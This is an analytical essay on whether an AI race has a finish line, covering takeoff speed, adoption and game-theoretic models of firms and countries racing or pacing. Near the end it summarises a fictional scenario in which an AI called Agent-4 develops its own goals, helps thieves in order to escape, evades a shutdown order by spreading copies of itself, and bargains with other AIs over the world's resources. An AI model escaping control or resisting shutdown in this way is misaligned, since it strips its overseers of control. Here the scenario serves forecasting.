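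They also concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. They object to racing toward it on the grounds that nobody knows how to make it safe. A reader who expects superintelligence soon could therefore accept most of their other arguments and still believe the race has a finish line.

### Whether slightly weaker AI would be nearly as powerful

Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds addresses this gap by considering what happens just before the most powerful AI arrives. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owner almost as much military power. The world would therefore have changed radically before anyone built the most powerful AI, and whoever built it first would face rivals with AI nearly as good, rather than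 rivals with the economies and armies of 2018.

Alexander makes the same point with a comparison to weapons. A country without nuclear weapons doesn't have a slightly worse weapon that can destroy half a city, but when the United States invented stealth bombers, its rivals still had planes that were a little less stealthy. Stafford and Trager thought AI was more like nuclear weapons. Alexander thinks it is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI rather than none. He makes an exception for a takeoff so fast that a single critical point separates transformative AI from everything before it.

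In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects an abrupt takeoff, debated the argument at length with Christiano. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would probably come first but denied that it would have nearly the same effects. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what he called the "brain tech" of humans, but far less than 10 percent of humans' impact on the world. Weaker AI may also run into obstacles that only stronger AI can get around. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if most of the delay comes from approval.

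Christiano's essay had already argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful, so a small change could make their descendants vastly more useful. AI developers, however, try to make every generation as useful as they can, which should leave fewer large gains for the next to make all at once. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can make many abilities possible at once, whatever the design was optimized for.

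Christiano's argument is most convincing for economic output, which companies constantly measure and try to improve. It is less convincing for conflict, where falling slightly short can mean failing completely, so the reward can jump even when capability rises smoothly. A first strike that destroys 95 percent of an enemy's nuclear missiles is nowhere near 95 percent as good as one that destroys them all, because the remaining missiles can still destroy the attacker's cities.

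Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more limited claim in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), one that allows for such jumps. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. They think a country may need a large lead to dominate the others, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level a one-level lead is enough. If a large lead is needed, no particular level is a finish line, and a country wins only by getting far enough ahead of its closest rival, as in the tug-of-war version of Vickers's patent race.

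Like Katzke and Futerman, they add that rivals might steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers, and that rapid self-improvement could cause the leader to lose control of its AI.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Another argument against a finish line is that countries gain power by using a technology widely, which takes much longer than inventing it. Jeffrey Ding developed this argument against the leading-sector theory in political science. He told ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that under this theory a country rises by producing brilliant inventors and stopping their discoveries from leaking abroad. Ding thinks AI is different because, like electricity, it has uses in almost every industry. He argues that it will make a country powerful only when ordinary businesses use it, and gave The Wire China the example of a small firm in Iowa.

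Ding's main evidence comes from earlier industrial revolutions. The United States became the leading economy between 1870 and 1914 although it was far from the frontier of scientific research. Drezner (2025), in *Book Review Roundtable • Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarizes the thesis as a claim that institutions must be flexible enough to spread innovations through most of the economy. Countries can also borrow most of the knowledge they need. According to an estimate in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), more than 90 percent of productivity improvements in high-income countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

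If adoption takes decades, a three-month lead in invention is a small part of the competition. A country that gets a model three months after its rival but puts it to use five years sooner ends up well ahead.

In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why adoption might stay slow even if AI improves quickly. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Developers make a more capable model, companies build products with it, users learn how to work with those products, and organizations and laws change to take advantage of them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the obvious drawbacks. A model that improved its own design would speed up the first stage without removing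 the limits on the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That claim looks doubtful now that AI is speeding up AI research, but their argument about adoption does not depend on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will be slow to spread. One reason to expect faster adoption this time is that earlier technologies needed people to redesign factories and retrain workers, while a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself.

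Slow adoption also gives more protection against economic dominance than against military defeat. A government that wanted to disable a rival's nuclear forces would not have to wait for small firms to adopt AI. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023) allowed that being first may matter more for military power than for growth, but added that an army can be the first to introduce an advanced system and still fail to adopt it throughout its branches. That failure matters less for an operation that needs only one unit, such as a cyberattack.

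### Whether this is a dispute about a word

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that a race needs a clearly defined goal. Countries compete to grow richer, but "there is no GDP race" because no level of national income counts as winning. They think a decisive strategic advantage could be the goal of an AI race, and doubt that anything else could. In 2025 they also denied that a race to human-level AI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models were free to download.

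The defense analyst Paul Scharre similarly denies that there is an AI arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated that AI makes up about 1 percent of the US defense budget and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition". But in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre warned that countries may cut corners on testing if they believe they are in an arms race. This could make AI more dangerous even if they are not in one.

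Competitors can also have a reason to cut corners when there is no finish line. In the opening example, whether the two developers hurried depended on how much a small lead was worth. The same is true if they compete each year for a share of that year's profit, as long as they look only one year ahead.

The absence of a finish line changes incentives if it makes losing less serious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a country without a decisive advantage could not dominate the others, which might eventually catch up. They revise a standard prisoner's dilemma to show how the winner's limited advantage and the dangers of racing affect a state's choice.

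| A state's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to advocates of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revisions | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower each state's payoff from 2 to 1 if both race, because racing is dangerous, and lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is harder to get than advocates think. A state that is certain its rival will hold back then gains nothing by racing. But if it has any doubt, racing is still the better choice, because it gives the same payoff if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore put much of their hope in agreements and deterrence, which could change what the rival does.

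This version keeps the payoff for holding back alone at 0, although the argument that there is no finish line suggests that it should be higher. If a state that falls behind can catch up later, falling behind is not a total loss. If that payoff were above 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing when the rival held back and better when the rival raced. People who agree that there is no finish line can therefore disagree about whether to hurry, depending on how bad they think it is to be behind for a while.

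### Staying ahead in a race without an end

*AI Race*, a guest article by Prasad and Welch in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues for going faster on the grounds that the race has no finish line. It responds to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Prasad and Welch distinguish two types of race.

| | Definite race | Indefinite race |
|---|---|---|
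| Finish line | Clear | None |
| Being ahead along the way | Unimportant | Important throughout |
| Winning or losing | Permanent | Reversible |
| Example | A marathon | The Anglo-German naval race |

Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to expand its navy and challenge Britain as the leading power in Europe. In 1906, Britain unveiled HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that was faster and had far more guns than its rivals, and both countries rushed to build ships like it. Each could undo any advantage the other gained by building more. Even Germany's defeat in the war that followed did not end the rivalry permanently, since Germany recovered and tried again a generation later.

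The race also had causes inside each country. Winston Churchill joked that the Admiralty had demanded six ships, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. The historian Lawrence Freedman makes a similar point about AI in an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), arguing that domestic pressure can lock states into competitions as much as real geopolitical need can.

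Prasad and Welch think AI competition will continue indefinitely and conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China at all times. If China briefly drew level and its leaders did not expect that to last, they might act against Taiwan while they could. Prasad and Welch call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term from the historian Nick Mulder. They also expect AI to increase economic growth, which decided the Second World War by letting the Allies outproduce their enemies. They would make an exception to staying ahead only if concerns about AI threatening human existence became overwhelming.

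In one of their historical examples, however, Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected to become more dependent on America, and so to be in a worse position, if they waited. By the same logic, a growing American lead could persuade China to act before it fell further behind. The naval race also suggests that countries can misjudge which technologies to stay ahead in. According to an editor's note in the article, navies had invested too little in submarines before the First World War, and the importance of aircraft carriers in the Second surprised many people.

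Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having and favor building it through chips, data centers and electricity. But they want governments to weigh that benefit against the risks of haste, as governments do when regulating medicines and cars. Haste leaves less time for testing and pushes armies to hand decisions to AI before they can supervise it. It may also provoke a rival to speed up, or to attack before losing the ability to defend itself. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) also rejects the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety rules to dominate AI.

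The two sides disagree about whether being briefly behind does lasting harm. Arbel and Tokson think a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards, while Prasad and Welch think even a very short lag can have long-term consequences. A company that sells the second-best coding assistant for a year loses some of that year's revenue, but a country that is weaker for a year might lose a war and be unable to recover its losses by catching up later. Prasad and Welch define an indefinite race as one in which losses are reversible, but their case for never falling behind depends on a loss that might be irreversible.

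The likelihood of such a loss depends on how close the rivals are to war. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen makes this point about nuclear weapons. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference during the Cold War.

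Both sides could therefore use the same calculation with different numbers. Suppose that being a year behind adds one percentage point to the risk of a major war, and that rushing to avoid falling behind adds half a point to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Rushing is then worthwhile only if the war would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks the lag adds only a tenth of a point to the risk of war should rush only if the war would be more than five times as bad as the catastrophe.

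Companies may have more reason to fear a short lag than countries do. A startup that loses its customers for a year can go bankrupt, while a country that falls behind for that long has time to recover. Another article from the Bennett School describes the fight for market share between leading AI companies as close to zero-sum, but warns against assuming the same about competition between their home countries.

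## Racing in a model that never ends

Competitors can have good reason to race even if nobody can win. Fudenberg and Koh show this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with a model of two AI firms that earn profits forever unless a disaster ends them. Whether the firms race or hold back depends mainly on how dangerous racing is and how much each firm's progress reduces the other's profits.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

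Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations for advanced AI. Firms create danger only by moving ahead of the threshold. They have no safety work to drop, unlike the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which gain speed by dropping precautions.

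The danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold there is a hazard, which may be constant or rise with how far capability exceeds the threshold. A pause does not remove this hazard until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, payoffs are continuous: a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at a rate of e^(αA − βB). Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.2, β is 0.1, and one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. A firm that is a year ahead then earns about 35 percent more than its rival, or 57 percent of their combined profit, which is far from winner-take-all.

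A lead can still last forever. Both firms have the same top speed, so a follower catches up only if the leader slows down. A follower cannot leapfrog the leader or catch up by copying it, though Arbel and Tokson expect copying to erode any lead in AI. If leads faded by themselves, a firm would gain less from racing than it does in this model.

### What racing and pacing are worth

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm goes at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing strategy, in which its speed depends on its position.

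| Position | Speed under the pacing strategy |
|---|---|
| Level with the rival, below the safety threshold | Full speed |
| Level, at the threshold | g, the speed of safety |
| Level, a little above the threshold | Pause until safety catches up |
| Level, far above the threshold | Full speed |
| Behind the rival | Full speed until it catches up |
| Ahead of the rival | Let the rival catch up, either now or after racing a little further, or race forever, whichever is worth most |

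Each strategy's value is easiest to calculate when both firms start at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. A profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate m is worth 1/(r + λ − m), where r is the firm's discount rate and λ is the hazard. Let r be 0.15 and g be 0.5. With the values of α and β above, profits grow at 0.10 a year if both firms race. If both pace, there is no hazard, but they advance half as fast, so profits grow at 0.05. Pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ), which is 12.5 at a hazard of 0.03 and 7.7 at a hazard of 0.08.

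At the lower hazard, each firm is better off if both race than if both pace, even though racing carries a 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years and eventually makes disaster certain. So neither firm wants an agreement to pace. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that they would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. At the higher hazard, racing carries a 55 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and both firms would be better off if both paced.

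### When each strategy is an equilibrium

Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing its own, given how its rival would respond. Comparing 10 with 7.7 does not test this. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, which are Nash equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold. Neither firm can gain by switching strategies at any position, including positions the two would never reach by following their strategies.

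When both firms are pacing, a firm that breaks away from the threshold at full speed stays at the front, because its rival can't go faster. It therefore faces the same hazard as if both raced, and it earns at least as much. If racing together is worth more than pacing together, either firm can get that higher value without the other's cooperation, so pacing is not an equilibrium. Otherwise, breaking away gains nothing, because the rival sees it and speeds up at once. With a constant hazard, pacing is therefore an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

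Racing is an equilibrium when the hazard λ is no more than (1 − g)α. If a leader at the threshold has a rival that will race no matter what, slowing to the speed of safety lets the leader avoid the hazard but reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. This cutoff is higher than the one for pacing because a firm loses more profit growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each gets back (1 − g)β of growth from the other's restraint.

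Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is below both cutoffs, both racing and pacing are when it is between them, and only pacing is when it is above both. The next table compares two industries where joint progress raises profits at the same rate, 0.10, but rivals hurt each other by different amounts. With g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10 with strong rivalry, and 0.05 and 0.06 with weak rivalry.

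| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria with strong rivalry (α = 0.20, β = 0.10) | Equilibria with weak rivalry (α = 0.12, β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing | Pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.08, joint racing is worth the same in both industries, and so is joint pacing, but firms race only in the industry with strong rivalry. The amount a firm loses when its rival advances therefore affects whether firms race, even with no prize at the end. This loss doesn't fully explain racing, because at a hazard of 0.03 the firms would race even if they could make binding promises. In Gan's baseline, which has a commercial prize at the end, the contest for that prize explains about 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing.

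A hazard above the upper cutoff rules out racing because a threat to race regardless is not credible. A firm that is level with a determined racer can't reduce the danger by slowing down, since its rival would still advance the frontier. But once the firm slows, the rival is the leader, and at such a hazard a leader prefers to slow down too. If the hazard varies with distance, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

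In the intermediate region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects from its rival, much as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm at the threshold has a small lead. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 times its initial annual profit. If it slows down and its rival races on after drawing level, it gets 0.340. If the rival starts pacing once they are level, their formula gives about 0.370. Slowing down would therefore lose the leader less than 2 percent if the rival keeps racing, and gain it about 7 percent if the rival paces. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too.

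### How the starting position and the speed of safety matter

A large lead can make restraint less likely. With the strong rivalry and a hazard of 0.08, a leader at the threshold under the pacing strategy slows down if its lead is less than about 3.9 years of full-speed work. With a larger lead, it races forever. A leader benefits from slowing down because the rival will eventually pace as well, but the rival does so only after catching up, and a leader with a large lead would have to wait too long for that. Aschenbrenner hopes that a country with a large lead will use part of it for safety. In this model, it might race instead, unless the hazard is above the upper cutoff, where a leader at the threshold slows down whatever the size of its lead.

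A pause that would have been worthwhile to firms early on can stop being worthwhile if they delay it, even though the danger is no smaller. Firms that are level but already above the threshold remain in danger until safety catches up, and their profits stop growing while they wait. With the same numbers, they pause if the wait is less than about 2.3 years and race if it is longer.

Faster safety progress favors pacing because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes worth 14.3 and the lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02, so firms could pace even at a hazard of 0.03. A higher hazard also favors pacing, and so does patience if the hazard grows with distance, since patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. But if the hazard is proportional to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety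 advances almost as fast as the firms can, because a race that barely outpaces safety takes a long time to become dangerous.

These results assume that both firms know the hazard. A firm that thought the hazard was 0.03 when it was really 0.08 would race when an agreement to pace would serve it better. Better evidence about the hazard could therefore change firms' behavior without changing their rewards.

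Firms can also base their choices on the whole history of the game. For example, both could pace until either one speeds up and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing from the threshold exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing, at every level of capability they would reach. The threat works because the firms always have more profit to lose, unlike in a game that ends when AGI arrives. When a firm's own progress is valuable enough, the firms can also cooperate by taking turns developing beyond the threshold, which can earn both of them more than pacing but carries some risk of disaster.

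### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study the case where a firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time, L, before releasing it. Until release, the model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

The delay lets a firm cheat by going at full speed for L years while its rival, seeing nothing wrong, continues at the safe speed, g. By the time the rival reacts, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L. If g is 0.5, a one-year delay produces a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. The rival can punish the cheater by racing, but it can't close the gap, so the cheater keeps its higher profits until a disaster occurs.

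Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive. The results below are for the strong rivalry in the earlier example.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None |
| 0.051 | 2.4 months |
| 0.055 | 1 year |
| 0.06 | 2.1 years |
| 0.08 | 8.2 years |
| 0.10 or more | Any delay |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only slightly above the level that makes pacing worthwhile, because a firm then has little to lose from a race and even a small head start can tempt it. At a hazard of 0.08, a delay of several years would not be enough to tempt it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI models, work inside the company.

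The assumption that an AI model has no effect before its release may not hold. An unreleased model can be dangerous if it escapes its developer's control, which would make secret racing more harmful to the cheater. It can also speed up its developer's research, which would make a hidden lead more valuable. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

Transparency has a more mixed effect if a firm that stops can't start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this case in an earlier model, which also has continuing profits and no finish line. Developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so the danger disappears when both firms stop. A firm that expects its rival to stop when it does keeps developing the technology until the hazard reaches the rate at which further progress would raise its profits. If that rate is 0.2 a year, as in the earlier example, the firm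 stops when the hazard reaches 0.2.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond this point. If firms find out only after a long enough delay, a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival followed, so racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If the delay is short, both eventually stop, but each would rather wait to confirm that the other has stopped first.

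Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever can both be equilibria. In that case, quicker detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so both may wait. Even quicker detection restores the equilibrium in which both stop immediately.

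Comments by two AI executives fit this pattern. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### Richardson's arms race

Long before AI, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, wrote down a model of an arms race with no end. Richardson had begun trying to describe the causes of war with equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. If x and y are the armaments of two countries, the equations are:

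dx/dt = ky − ax + p

dy/dt = lx − by + q

The left-hand sides are the rates at which each country's armaments change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's armaments, while a and b measure how much the cost of its own armaments restrains it. The remaining terms, p and q, stand for grievances and can be negative if a country is content.

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explain that armaments settle at a stable level if ab is greater than kl. For example, if a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and both grievances are 10, each country ends up with armaments of 20. If k and l rise to 1.2, kl exceeds ab, so each increase provokes a larger one and both countries' armaments grow without limit. A runaway race can happen even if neither country has a grievance, so an arms buildup isn't good evidence of aggressive intentions.

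Richardson tested the equations on the combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases fit a runaway race starting from about £195 million. Spending above that level roughly doubled each year, from about £4 million in 1909 to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million in the following years.

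The fit is impressive but rests on only five years of data. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, could produce the same growth without any reaction to a rival. Most reviews find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

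The countries in Richardson's model do not weigh costs and benefits. Richardson wrote that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Only expense restrains the countries, whereas the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* slow down because they foresee a disaster. Smith also mentions Brito and Intriligator's argument that the equations do not suit technologies with increasing returns, where being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Self-improving AI might be such a technology.

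### Who tries hardest in an endless race

A third model without an end, from Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), concerns ordinary innovation. Two firms innovate repeatedly, and the gap between them is the difference in how many innovations each has made. It changes partly by chance and partly through effort. The models predict different things about who tries hardest. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a patent race, which does end.

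| Model | Rivals are level | One rival is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing strategy, at the safety threshold | Both keep to the speed of safety | The follower races, and the leader may race too |
| Richardson, two otherwise identical countries | Both arm at the same rate | The weaker country gains on the stronger one |
| Hörner | Effort is not generally at its highest | The leader invests to make its lead last, and a follower invests to avoid falling further behind |
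| Fudenberg and colleagues, patent race | Both compete hard | The follower gives up if it has no hope of becoming the favorite |

In Richardson's equations the weaker country never gives up, because a stronger rival only alarms it more. In a version where each country reacts to the gap between their arms instead of to the rival's total, neither feels pressure to arm when they are level. That version is always stable, so Richardson thought it couldn't adequately describe a world in which arms races happen. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) returned to a 1939 version of the equations that includes a measure of "submissiveness", to allow for the possibility that arms overawe an opponent as well as provoke it.

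Hörner's result means that a gap between competitors does not necessarily reduce their effort. Even without a final prize, the leading firm may work harder to make its lead too large to close, since a lasting lead brings benefits in every later period.

More effort does not always increase the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a follower racing to catch up adds no risk while it remains behind, because the hazard depends only on the leader. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, by contrast, a follower can cause a disaster by deploying something it does not understand. Which assumption fits AI better depends on whether a weaker, poorly tested system can cause a catastrophe when a stronger, better tested one has not.

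An experiment on endless research races only partly supports Hörner. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, found that participants invested most when they were close together, but that in most versions of the game one competitor eventually became entrenched in the lead. In theory, small changes in the game should have determined whether competition lasted, but participants' strategies changed much less than predicted. This is a reason to be wary of exact cutoffs such as a hazard of 0.05.

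## The view that takeoff speed does not settle who gets what

The first two views tie the reward to the speed of takeoff. Kokotajlo argued in 2019, however, that one project could win outright even in a gradual takeoff, and a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 describes a fast takeoff in which nobody wins everything. If both outcomes are possible, a modeler who knows how fast takeoff will be still doesn't know which payoff to use.

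### How one project could win a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even in that case, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

On this view, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could probably have conquered them at any time since the Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it becomes 100 times faster, about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought the leader could keep one for several years by hoarding its discoveries, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much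 as research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

One commenter doubted that better weapons would be enough. Kokotajlo had imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910, but the industry of 1910 could not have kept Germany's tanks fueled. The United States had roughly a 30-year advantage in Afghanistan and still lost politically. Christiano objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology gives up money it could spend on computing power, so it falls behind projects that trade. He agreed, however, that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

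In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed the mistake. He compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

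Suppose, for example, that the leader has 300 secret ideas, its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, and everyone's progress then becomes ten times as fast.

| | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that rivals gain in a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lead needed for domination, in years | 30 | 3 |
| Lead needed for domination, in ideas | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Time rivals need to gain 300 ideas | 3 years | Under 4 months |

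The speed-up divides both the lead the project needs and the lead it has by ten, so the project gets no closer to domination. It still needs 2,700 more secret ideas. Collecting them would take 27 years at 100 a year, or about five and a half years at 500 a year. A larger stock of ideas would also speed up the project's research, shortening both times.

Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely research is spread, which he described as close to the opposite of his original conclusion. But he still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that small groups have often taken control of large ones. A company might take over the US government through lobbying and persuasion, without having to outproduce or fight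 it.

In the revised argument, the concentration of research matters more than the speed of takeoff. A gradual takeoff gives more competitors time to join, but they may still do little of the important work.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also dominate the others economically, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examines this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

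When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay constant. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do most work, because a country could then spend its output on more workers, which would produce more output. In his illustration, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k is a constant. A larger economy therefore grows faster. If one country starts with 60 percent of world output and a rival bloc with 40 percent, the country has 86 percent once it has grown tenfold and 98 percent once it has grown a hundredfold. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

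Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, which makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and it would need more than half before it could outgrow the other countries if they traded among themselves. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70 percent if the country gained as much as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's share rose eightfold. A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight gives a share of 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

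Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection, and Arbel and Tokson also emphasize it. The leader's own companies would make copying easier by selling abroad. AI can design a robot, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by working with, say, German manufacturers. The new robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is most likely to make that effort, perhaps by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

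For a single company, the main constraint is time. Davidson imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months after acquiring $1 trillion worth of factories and equipment. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To overtake it within the nine months, the company would have to double its factories and equipment about once a month, which would bring their value to $512 trillion. Davidson considers this unlikely, though he later decided it was more plausible than he had first thought, because the company's AI would improve greatly before the nine months began.

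RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes a related way for an early lead to become permanent. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use brings in money, and the leader reinvests the money in better AI and more infrastructure. Once this cycle is strong enough, rivals can't catch up through new policies or market competition alone. A companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that a country might benefit from leading in adoption and infrastructure even without the most advanced AI. Ding argues that being first to invent something matters little because adoption is slow. If RAND's cycle is strong, being first to adopt an invention could matter a great deal, and a gradual takeoff could still have one winner.

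### How a fast takeoff could end in a bargain

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional account of a close race. In early 2027, the American company OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by a month and the Chinese company DeepCent by more than six months. OpenBrain's lead then grows, and by September it has Agent-4, an AI better than any human at AI research, but by November the company has lost almost everything.

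Theft is one reason. Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's models twice. The second time, Agent-4, which has developed its own goals, helps them so that it can escape. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge to catch up. The US government then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and sells most of the company's computing power to Elaris. Agent-4 responds by spreading copies of itself online, and more than a dozen countries start using it.

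The United States narrowly regains the lead in December, but its rivals act before it can extend that lead. Iran attacks an Elaris data center with drones, while Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The three strongest AIs then make a deal. DeepCent's AI will get half of the resources in space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elaris's AI a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. They design another AI to enforce the deal and run it on most of the world's AI chips, so that none of the three can break the deal after becoming stronger.

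This story shows that a fast takeoff without a single winner is coherent, but not that it is likely. Its author thinks the deal could also have failed and led to a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything. The companies don't stay level. By the time of the bargain, the American government has combined them, and the division is between AIs and countries.

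The shares also don't match the parties' capabilities. DeepCent's AI and Agent-4 would probably lose a war, but they get three-quarters of space because they are more willing to risk one than Elaris's AI is. A divided reward can differ greatly from a continuous payoff based on capability, because part of it may go to whoever makes the most credible threats.

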